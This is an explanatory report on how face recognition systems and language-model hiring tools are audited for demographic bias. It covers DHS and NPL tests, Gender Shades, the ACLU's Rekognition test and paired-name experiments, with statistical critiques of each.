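The Maryland Test Facility, a research laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has operated since 2014. Companies provide cameras and matching software, and volunteers from the general public try them. These tests are cooperative audits, but since DHS buys face recognition for borders and airports, they are not third-party audits of the products it uses. They are also less open than NIST's tests, because agreements with the companies may require the researchers to hide product names. A published paper might report only on "face1" and "face2".

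In 2018 the facility tested 11 commercial face capture systems on 333 volunteers, according to *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020). Every system failed to photograph some volunteers. The test produced 3,324 face images, about 9% fewer than if each system had photographed every volunteer once.

In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues analysed how long each system took and how high its photos scored when compared with other photos of the same person. The lightness of a volunteer's facial skin predicted these scores better than self-reported race did. The effect of skin tone varied with the camera, and in the most accurate system it almost disappeared. At least part of the gap in scores therefore arose when the camera took the photo, before software compared the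 faces.

Poor exposure is one likely reason. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that in a later DHS test of four capture systems and ten matching systems, some cameras struggled to get the exposure right for darker-skinned volunteers, and had a milder form of the same problem with very pale ones. In a set of slides, Sirotin (2021), a researcher at the facility, suggests adjusting the lighting, moving the camera and asking people to take off their glasses. The slides link skin lightness to a camera's dynamic range and colour balance, and height to its distance and angle. They list no corresponding measure of image quality for sex or age, so better photography may do little to reduce the gaps by sex and age.

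In May 2019 the facility's researchers photographed 345 volunteers with nine devices and measured their skin tone directly with a calibrated instrument. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) compared these readings with estimates of skin tone from photos, and found that the estimates varied considerably between images of the same person. An auditor's estimates from stored photos may therefore reflect the lighting instead of skin tone. The test also compared the new photos with others taken one to five years earlier, which is more realistic than comparing photos from the same day.

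More recent events were larger. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) uses data from two, with 1,857 and 1,645 volunteers. The researchers still left out about 100 people from each who chose "Other" as their race or did not give their sex as female or male, because there were too few of them to analyse.

A DHS report dated August 2023, with data up to 2021, found much the same pattern as in 2018. According to Biometric Update, same-person scores were lower for people with darker skin in 57% of the models tested, and for people wearing glasses in 96%. Results for older people had improved notably. A lower same-person score causes an error only if it falls below the system's threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, the system may still recognise everyone in two groups whose scores average 0.93 and 0.95. The 57% figure therefore doesn't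 measure how many people a gate would turn away.

DHS has since tested eight of its own uses of face capture and recognition at three agencies, including border control and airport security. It did so under a directive that requires thorough testing for unintended bias, MeriTalk reported.

### Impostors of the same age, sex and race

The Maryland researchers also changed how testers think about false matches. The easiest way to estimate a false match rate is to pair people at random, but many of those pairs will be a man and a woman, or a teenager and a pensioner, whom software rarely confuses. Howard, Sirotin and Vemury (2019), in *The Effect of Broad and Specific Demographic Homogeneity on the Imposter Distributions*, found that a commercial algorithm was more likely to falsely match people who shared demographic characteristics. The hundredfold increase that Grother and colleagues cite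 for pairs of the same age, sex and race also comes from DHS research.

A seller who quotes only the false match rate for random pairs is describing the easiest case. Suppose that rate is one in 100,000, and the rate for similar people is one in 1,000. Searching a list of 500 random faces would produce a false match for about 0.5% of people who aren't on the list. If everyone on the list had the same age, sex and race as the person in the photo, the figure would be about 39%, assuming independent comparisons.

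This effect does not seem to occur in iris recognition, which the researchers used for comparison. People whose faces an algorithm scores as similar apparently don't have similar irises, so the problem is specific to faces.

### NPL's volunteers and the police photos

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested four companies' face recognition software for British police. All four tests use data from the summer of 2022, when NPL recruited about 400 people through agencies that supply actors and extras, and from among police cadets aged 12 to 18. The later tests used 401 of them:

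| Self-defined ethnicity | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and other | 8 | 16 |

NPL took mugshot-style photos of each volunteer and also photographed them with phones and ordinary cameras. The volunteers took selfies and walked past police face recognition cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. NPL estimated that the crowds they walked among totaled about 130,000 people over five days. The Metropolitan Police supplied the database with about 180,000 custody photos of some 116,000 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

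The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes its test of Cognitec's software as a technology evaluation because NPL ran the software on stored images, though every search used a volunteer's photo. In 3,513 searches, the database held a mugshot-style picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, NPL left that picture out, so anyone the software returned above the threshold was a false match.

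The police photos alone would not have been enough, because a tester who searched for an unknown face could not be sure whether that person was in the database. NPL therefore discarded all alerts for members of the street crowd. It also had to check whether its volunteers had police records, and removed four people from the database after very high scores suggested that they were volunteers.

The Home Office commissioned the Cognitec test with two police bodies and published the report in December 2025, according to its *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). Police forces use this software to search the Police National Database, which the Home Office provides jointly with the National Police Chiefs' Council. NPL is separate from the developer and the buyer, but the buyer commissioned the work.

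### Cognitec's software

Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when NPL applied thresholds to the searches for people who weren't in the database:

| Threshold | True matches found | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
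| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so an audit that divided people by race alone would not have shown that the burden fell almost entirely on Black women. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, although chance could explain the difference.

The gap between Black and white people is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. However, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, for the white rate is as large as the rate itself, because only one white volunteer had any errors. One more white volunteer with a false match could have halved the ratio. For Black women, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the rate of roughly 5% to 15%.

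Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches but shifted the gap between racial groups to missed matches. The software found 97.9% of true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The rate for Black men was 83.0%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the software is used. NPL argues that in a police search, a false match can make someone in the database a suspect, while a missed match generally does little harm to the person in the photo. Missed matches do make the tool less useful to police, and forces complained after the threshold was briefly raised, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

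NPL also estimated whose faces would wrongly appear at the top of the list in such searches. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of these wrong candidates and white men 4%. When NPL adjusted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. NPL correctly concluded that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the software's bias. But Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests, so their share of the wrong candidates was still about nine times their share of the searches. NPL kept the database balanced in this calculation, and a real database with fewer Black women would probably produce fewer false matches to them.

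### Idemia, Corsight and NEC

The other three tests used the same volunteers and police photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers software for a planned national matching service, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) covers the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police used for both purposes. The thresholds in the table are not comparable between companies.

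| Software and images | Threshold | True matches found | FPIR, about 180,000 photos | Result at a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, photos | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | At 0.80: Black 5.5%, white 0.04% |
| Idemia, photos | 3,500 | 100% | 0% | At 2,010: Black 6.6%, white 3.5% |
| Corsight, street video | 55 | 89% | 0.17% | At 50: Black 1.7%, white 0% |
| NEC, street video | 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | At 0.56: 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white people had false matches |

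Idemia's software clearly performed best on photos. Its lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and its highest for a false match was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. No threshold eliminated all errors with Cognitec's software. Outside that range, Idemia's error rates also differed between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, it missed about 10% of true matches for Black women and 5% for Black men.

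A perfect score on these photos is limited evidence of accuracy. NPL took the volunteers' pictures over one or two days, and generally retook them if they were blurred or the person's eyes were shut. But a detective may have a grainy image of someone whose mugshot is ten years old. NPL also identified the error-free range from the same data on which it reported no errors, and there might be no such range for harder photos. Even for photos of this quality, finding no false matches among 60 Black women is compatible, by the rule of three, with up to 5% of Black women being prone to them.

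At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software gave seven false alerts, for one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The woman must have accounted for five of them, because the average rate for the 60 Black women was 0.83%, which is the result if one of them triggered false alerts on five of ten walks. At a threshold of 50, the software gave 21 false alerts for ten people, none of them white, and NPL found the differences statistically significant.

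The vendors' different scoring scales caused confusion. Biometric Update reported that Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, said it would set the threshold at "0.6 or above", a figure that the campaign group Big Brother Watch traced to the test of NEC's software. A threshold of 60 on Corsight's scale turned out to produce very few false alerts, but nobody could have known that from NEC's results.

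The four tests are also not fully independent evidence. In all of them, people in their twenties had the most false matches or tied for the most. This could be a general weakness of face recognition, or a few of the same young volunteers may happen to resemble many people in the police photos. Mansfield found one volunteer who matched five different people at scores above 0.6, and could not explain why. Finding out which explanation is right would require testing new volunteers.

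### What the street video revealed

NPL's street tests revealed problems that testing on portraits could not. On the busiest day in London, NEC's software recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other pedestrians hid shorter people from the camera. Most of the under-20s were cadets who came that day, so their low overall recognition rate (84%) partly reflects how crowded the street was. An auditor who looked only at age could have blamed the software's handling of young faces.

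In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras failed. The police installed a single replacement without the usual adjustments, and the software recognised far fewer people until NPL changed the settings to accept smaller faces and faces at more of an angle. Similar changes in London raised the share of people recognised from 85% to 89%, but also raised the FPIR from 0.25% to 0.30%, because some of the additional face images were of poor quality.

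NEC's recognition rate ranged from 83% to 94% between days, varying about as much as it did between demographic groups. In the Corsight test, more of the Black volunteers had attended on the day with the best results, which probably made the software look better for Black people than it would have if each group had been spread evenly over the days.

### The dispute over NEC's software

Mansfield found no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, two at 0.62 (both from one Black volunteer) and up to 12 at 0.60. He reported a statistically significant difference, with more Black people falsely matched, only at 0.58 and below. He recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above. The Met has since said there was no statistically significant bias at these settings.

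Pete Fussey, a professor who had independently reviewed the Met's use of the technology, argued that the sample was too small to support this claim, according to Biometric Update. He also objected that there were no false matches to assess at the settings supposedly free of bias, according to EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog. Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same report as confirming "significant race and sex biases" that police could mitigate by adjusting settings. The false alerts support this for race at the lower thresholds, but not for sex, since 16 women and 17 men had false matches at a threshold of 0.56.

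Fussey is right that a test without errors can't show that errors are equally common across demographic groups. Such a test does show that errors are uncommon, which matters more to the people walking past the cameras. NPL also made the test deliberately hard by using a watchlist about 18 times as long as any the Met had used. For a list of 10,000, NPL estimated one false alert per 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.60. EU Law Analysis adds that 400 faces is a small sample for a technology that scans millions. The number of people scanned in use doesn't affect how precisely a test measures an error rate, but when millions are scanned, even very rare errors will affect many people.

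The figures at 0.60 are more troubling than "not statistically significant" suggests. With the adjusted camera settings, seven volunteers had false alerts: four Asian and three Black. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if race made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be white is 0.55^7, or about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, a group that made 26% of the walks. If age made no difference, the chance of that is less than one in 10,000.

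The calculation for race is only suggestive, because anyone who chooses a comparison after seeing the results can find a striking one. The result for age is too extreme to dismiss for that reason. NPL's conclusion that false alerts at this threshold were equitable by age is therefore hard to accept, at least on the ground that the difference was not significant.

### When NPL calls a system equitable

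In its reports on NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, NPL considers a system equitable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- There is no difference between groups, for example because there are no false matches.
- The difference is not statistically significant.
- The difference is inconsequential for the people affected.

The 2026 report on Corsight words the rule differently, but a difference that isn't significant still passes.

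The second condition makes it easier for a system to pass when the sample is small. The later tests included 60 Black women and 82 white women. If the software falsely matched none of the white women, it would have to falsely match at least four of the Black women for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard exact test for small samples. Software that falsely matched three of the Black women, or one in 20, would therefore count as equitable.

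Taking about ten photos of each person doesn't make up for the small number of volunteers, because searches that reuse a face are not independent. NPL sensibly calculates an error rate for each volunteer and then compares the averages, but each comparison then includes only a few dozen people. NPL did not correct for making many comparisons, so some of the differences it found statistically significant may be due to chance.

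NEC's results for Black women show how arbitrary the rule can be. The software recognised them on 83% of their walks, compared with 90% for the other groups. A gap at least this large would occur by chance 5.1% of the time, just above NPL's 5% limit, so NPL judged the system equitable by race and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points. A few more volunteers could have changed that judgment, even with the same software.

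The third condition is more useful because it concerns harm. In the Corsight report, NPL applied police guidance that in most situations fewer than one person in 1,000 should trigger a false alert. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 people on the watchlist, it expected about one Black woman in 375 to trigger one, and judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 people on the list, the estimate was one in 3,700, so the same software passed at the same threshold. The relative gap between groups hadn't changed, but it would have harmed few people on any one day. A force that uses the system every week could still produce many false alerts over time, nearly all of them for people in the same groups.

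NPL applies this limit to its best estimate and ignores the uncertainty. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 people on the list, the estimate for Black women is one in 1,200, which is within the guidance. But it comes from a single volunteer, and a rough 95% interval extends to about one in 400. A stricter rule would require the whole interval for every group to lie below the limit. Under that rule, Corsight's software would still pass at a threshold of 50 with the short list. At 55 with the long list, NPL would have tested too few people to decide whether it passed.

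## Tests of products by outsiders without the company's consent

NIST and NPL test software that a developer or a police force has handed over. Many companies also rent out software through a public programming interface, or API. A customer uploads a photo and gets back an answer, such as a label or a list of similar faces. An outsider can open an account, upload photos of people from different groups and count the errors without the company's consent or knowledge.

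This black-box access lets outsiders measure a gap between groups but not explain it. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract are often restricted to testing a system after deployment, while those with one can typically test it beforehand. Journalists' audits typically start even later, after a tip from someone who has seen the system cause harm. The results can still inform later buyers, such as a police force that hasn't yet subscribed.

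### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three products that guess whether a face is male or female. They first checked whether existing photo sets were good enough. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, only 22 (4.4%) were women with darker skin. Software that misclassified all 22 could still have been 95.6% accurate.

They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and the portraits were free to use. Three people labelled each face, judging sex from names, titles and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The dermatologist used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and helps doctors assess skin cancer risk. Because a photo gives only a rough idea of skin type,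 the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. None of the three had published accuracy figures for this task in its documentation.

| Share misclassified | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
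| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper labels these rates as 1 − PPV, but they add up to the overall figures only if they are the share of each group that the software got wrong.)

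Chance can't explain gaps this large. The 95% confidence interval for Microsoft's error rate is roughly 16% to 26% for darker-skinned women, while the rule of three puts the rate for lighter-skinned men below 0.8%.

Photo quality was a more serious concern, because the European portraits were generally sharper and varied less in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, who had consistent photos and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else in the group. This is good evidence that photo quality was not the whole explanation. However, the group had only 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for lighter-skinned women could have been as high as 11%.

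The audit still doesn't prove that skin tone caused the errors. The researchers point out that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the training data. An outsider can't check this without seeing that data.

The audit was also not completely independent of the companies, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out. Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate, but its results in the paper were still unflattering.

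### Guessing sex and recognising people

Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited this audit and a similar one as evidence against face recognition, which neither audit had tested. Software that guesses sex sorts one photo into one of two categories, while face recognition compares two photos, so getting someone's sex wrong is a different error from mistaking them for somebody else.

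The objection is correct, and readers can't calculate a false match rate from the table above. Even its pattern only partly holds for face recognition. In NIST's mugshots, Black people had the fewest missed matches, which a reader of *Gender Shades* would not have predicted. But NIST did find more false positives for women and for people born in Africa, so people were right to suspect that recognition software also had demographic gaps.

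Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, and nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women. If the researchers had divided the results only by skin type, they would have found error rates of 16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin, and might have concluded that the product was bad at classifying all darker-skinned people.

### Did naming the companies improve their products?

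The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 with the companies' names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018. Security researchers similarly warn a company about a flaw before announcing it.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
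|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The results do not establish that public criticism made the difference, because the table has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose these two companies at random. They added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police. To measure the effect of being named, they would have needed 2017 results for all five companies, and ideally a random choice of which ones to name.

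Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, but that doesn't settle the question either. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1%, so almost any general improvement in the software would have most helped the group with the highest error rate.

IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so it probably prompted or hastened at least those two, though nobody outside the companies knows what they had already planned. The evidence is weaker for Face++, which said little about the audit in English.

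The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers had not shared their photo set, but the paper described it well enough for a company to rebuild it and tune its software to those portraits. The follow-up also ignored photos in which the software found no face, so a product could lower its error rate by failing to detect difficult faces. Such exclusions can greatly change the result. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, about a fifth of what the outsiders measured, because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

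Buolamwini co-wrote both studies, so the follow-up partly assessed her own influence. Other researchers could repeat the test, but not on the old versions of the software.

Amazon rejected the findings. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, the company said, as NIST does, that face analysis and face recognition are separate tools. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* reports that Amazon also said it had released a new version in November, after the test but before the findings were published. Amazon's internal test on 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups found "no significant difference" in how accurately the software guessed their sex. An outsider would need the error counts for each group, including separate counts for women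 and men, to judge that result.

### The ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition

Amazon couldn't use the same defence against an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, because that test did involve face recognition. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition, Amazon's service, and searched them for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. In the test, which cost $12.33 to run, the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people in the arrest photos.

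Nearly 40% of the false matches, presumably 11 of the 28, were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. So the software wrongly matched about 10% of members of colour and 4% of white members. If race made no difference, there would be about a 1.5% chance that 11 or more of the 28 would be people of colour.

The test can't show how much of this gap came from the software. If a large share of the arrest photos were of Black people, that alone could have produced more false matches for Black members of Congress. Comparitech, a product comparison website, reported that the ACLU did not publish its test data, so outsiders can't separate the two causes. The combined effect still matters because police would also search arrest photos.

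Amazon objected mainly to the threshold. Matt Wood, a leader of its machine learning team, wrote that 80% was suitable for identifying objects or celebrities but "far too low" for police work, for which Amazon recommended 99%. GeekWire reported that Amazon repeated the test at 99% with a database of 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

This was a fair point about the software. The "confidence" score measures how similar two faces are, not the chance that a match is right, so the default setting does not imply that 20% of matches would be wrong. By the search formula used earlier, 28 false matches in 535 searches of 25,000 faces imply a false match rate of roughly one in 470,000. At that rate, a database of 850,000 faces would have produced false matches for more than 80% of members. If Amazon's result is correct, the higher threshold greatly reduced false matches. It must also have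 caused more missed matches.

The ACLU replied that it had used the product as Amazon supplied it. It said that Amazon didn't ask customers what they wanted Rekognition for, and that Amazon's own website showed an 80% threshold for verifying users by their faces. Amazon's advice also seemed to change. The ACLU (2018) pointed out that the company had recommended 95% for police on 26 July and 99% the next day, while a 2017 guide that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used 85%.

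The sheriff's office, then the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, did not follow any of this advice. It told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Deputies saw five possible matches for every search, whatever the scores, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Business Insider. One of the office's slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. The office said its investigators could not act on a match alone, and Amazon said ignoring the 99% advice was not irresponsible use.

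So the ACLU and Amazon were arguing about a setting that the known police customer didn't use. The risk to an innocent person there depended on how well the deputies judged the five faces, and neither side had tested that.

The ACLU could have avoided the threshold dispute by reporting results at several thresholds, for a few dollars more. Comparitech later compared 1,959 US and British politicians with four sets of 25,000 arrest photos. At a threshold of 90%, Rekognition misidentified 12 politicians. Six were not white, although non-white people made up only about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of the UK Parliament. The racial gap may therefore persist at a higher threshold. But 12 people are too few to measure it, the makeup of the arrest photos could again have contributed, and 90% is still well below Amazon's recommendation.

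### Which audits led to action

*Gender Shades* had far more influence than most academic audits. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. The effects of the academic work were often unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm mentioned accountability. Many of the prominent papers had co-authors from large technology companies, who usually examined their employers' own systems. Few of these papers called for systemic change.

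Journalists had the clearest effects. After reporting by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup, the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements, and an algorithm that favoured rich urban patients for liver transplants was abandoned. Campaigners often got results through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to assistance for people with developmental disabilities.

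Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit is more likely to lead to change if it names a specific target and makes specific demands. They consider this more important than whether the audit happens before or after deployment. An insider may find a problem early but be unable to persuade managers to fix it, and an outsider who finds it later can still tell the public.

This is plausible, and it fits the response to *Gender Shades*, but the comparison between fields is uneven. The reviewers searched conference proceedings widely for academic papers, which brought in many obscure ones, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets. The full set of audits that local newspapers have attempted might look much less impressive. The review also doesn't show whether naming a company causes change or whether auditors tend to name companies when the evidence is already strong.

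### Legal and practical obstacles

Outsiders' main advantage is that they can choose which question to test. Although Amazon could stay out of NIST's tests, it had no way to stop the ACLU from opening an account. The ACLU also didn't need permission to publish its results or name the product.

An outsider who uses a product in ways that its maker doesn't advertise may violate the terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. *Gender Shades* largely avoided this problem because it used the products as any software developer with an account would. An auditor who needs hundreds of fake user profiles, for instance to test which job advertisements men and women see, runs a greater legal risk. Companies can also retaliate or attack the auditor's methods, and an outsider may not have the data to answer them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers"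 get data from large online platforms, but that doesn't help someone testing a face recognition product.

Outsiders who use an API are also testing only one component of the finished service. A bank might add its own threshold, a second photo or a human check, and the API results would not include their effects. A customer can also ignore the score altogether, as happened in the Washington County case.

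Finally, the company can change the product at any time. When *Gender Shades* became public, its results were about nine months old, and IBM was about to replace the tested version. Amazon released a new version between the follow-up test and its publication. An auditor can record the date and version of every test, keep the photos private and test them again after each update. But if the company withdraws the old version, nobody can check the original result, and people whom the software misjudged before the update may be unable to prove it.

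## Experiments that change only the applicant's apparent race or sex

The ACLU could not tell how much of the racial gap in its test came from Amazon's software and how much from the arrest photos. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor submits inputs that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, such as the name on a job application. Any consistent difference in the results must come from that sign.

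Researchers developed the method to study people. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document discrimination that the law did not yet forbid. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large tests in which matched Black and white people looked for homes. But no two people are exactly alike, and a landlord might respond to a difference that the researchers hadn't noticed. Written applications give researchers much more control, so they have largely replaced in-person visits.

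In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names (roughly 9.7% against 6.5%), according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

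### How to run a paired test on software

1. Choose a decision, such as whether to interview an applicant, and write the instructions that the software will get.
2. Collect or invent applications and remove details that would contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.
3. Make a copy for each group, changing only the name or another signal. Use many names per group, so that one unusual name can't produce the result.
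4. Submit every copy. If the software compares applicants side by side, swap their order and repeat.
5. Compare the results within each pair.

Mistakes in the matching can create a false gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) at first seemed to find that rewording their instructions lowered Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But in that part of the experiment, the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

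They also checked that their test could detect bias by planting some in the data. When they planted a gap of 0.50 places in a ranking, they measured 0.48, but they couldn't reliably distinguish planted gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

### A worked example

Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, for a separate "yes" or "no" on each applicant in 24,024 pairs. In 22,628 pairs, both applicants got the same answer. In 953, only the applicant with the white name got a yes, and in 443, only the one with the Black name did.

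Write b and c for these last two numbers and n for the number of pairs. Then:

- Gap = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points
- Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 0.155 points
- 95% confidence interval = 2.12 ± 1.96 × 0.155, or 1.82 to 2.43 points

The interval excludes zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, although four came from each job advertisement. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements and got the same interval.

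Pairing makes the estimate much more precise, because differences in qualifications cancel out. If the model had said yes to half of all applicants, a comparison of two unrelated groups of 24,024 each would have had a margin of error of about 0.9 points, three times the paired test's margin. Small paired tests can still miss a gap like this one. With 200 pairs and the same rates, an auditor would expect about eight pairs favouring the white name and four favouring the Black name. The interval would run from about −1.4 to +5.4 points, which includes zero.

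### The first tests of language models

Two studies from 2024 had opposite results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put 120 first names on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's every time. These percentages show how often the differences were significant, not how large they were.

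In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight language models for a hiring score from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The researchers thought the models might be responding to the district's diversity, but GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when they substituted a mostly white district in West Virginia.

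### Results for newer models

Research from 2026 covers many more models. Gao and colleagues tested 14, and Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona had ten smaller models choose which of two candidates to interview. Keita and colleagues asked five models, most of them older, to estimate each applicant's salary.

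| Study | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for sex | GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Nine of the other 13 models favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and ten of 12 favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 |
| Bone and colleagues | 760 pairs of candidates, with one candidate in eight versions | Most models favoured Black, female and younger applicants |
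| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 applications under 40 names, for each of hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | All five models gave men higher salary estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Gaps by race were less consistent |

In the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models' shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white ones, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The estimate is precise, but the test used only 12 applications. A name can change only a close decision, so if most of the 12 were clearly strong or clearly weak, the names had little chance to affect the result.

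The largest consistent gap was by age, which most of these studies didn't test. Bone and colleagues changed the graduation year so that an applicant appeared to be either at most 35 or at least 45. In the finished versions of the models, callback rates were 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points lower for the older applicants.

### Why the direction varies

Gao and colleagues attribute the change since GPT-3.5 to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. In their explanation, the original training text contains a preference for white men, and developers have since overcorrected. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model in the study, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women and minority applicants higher. The two teams gave the model different tasks and may have used different versions of it.

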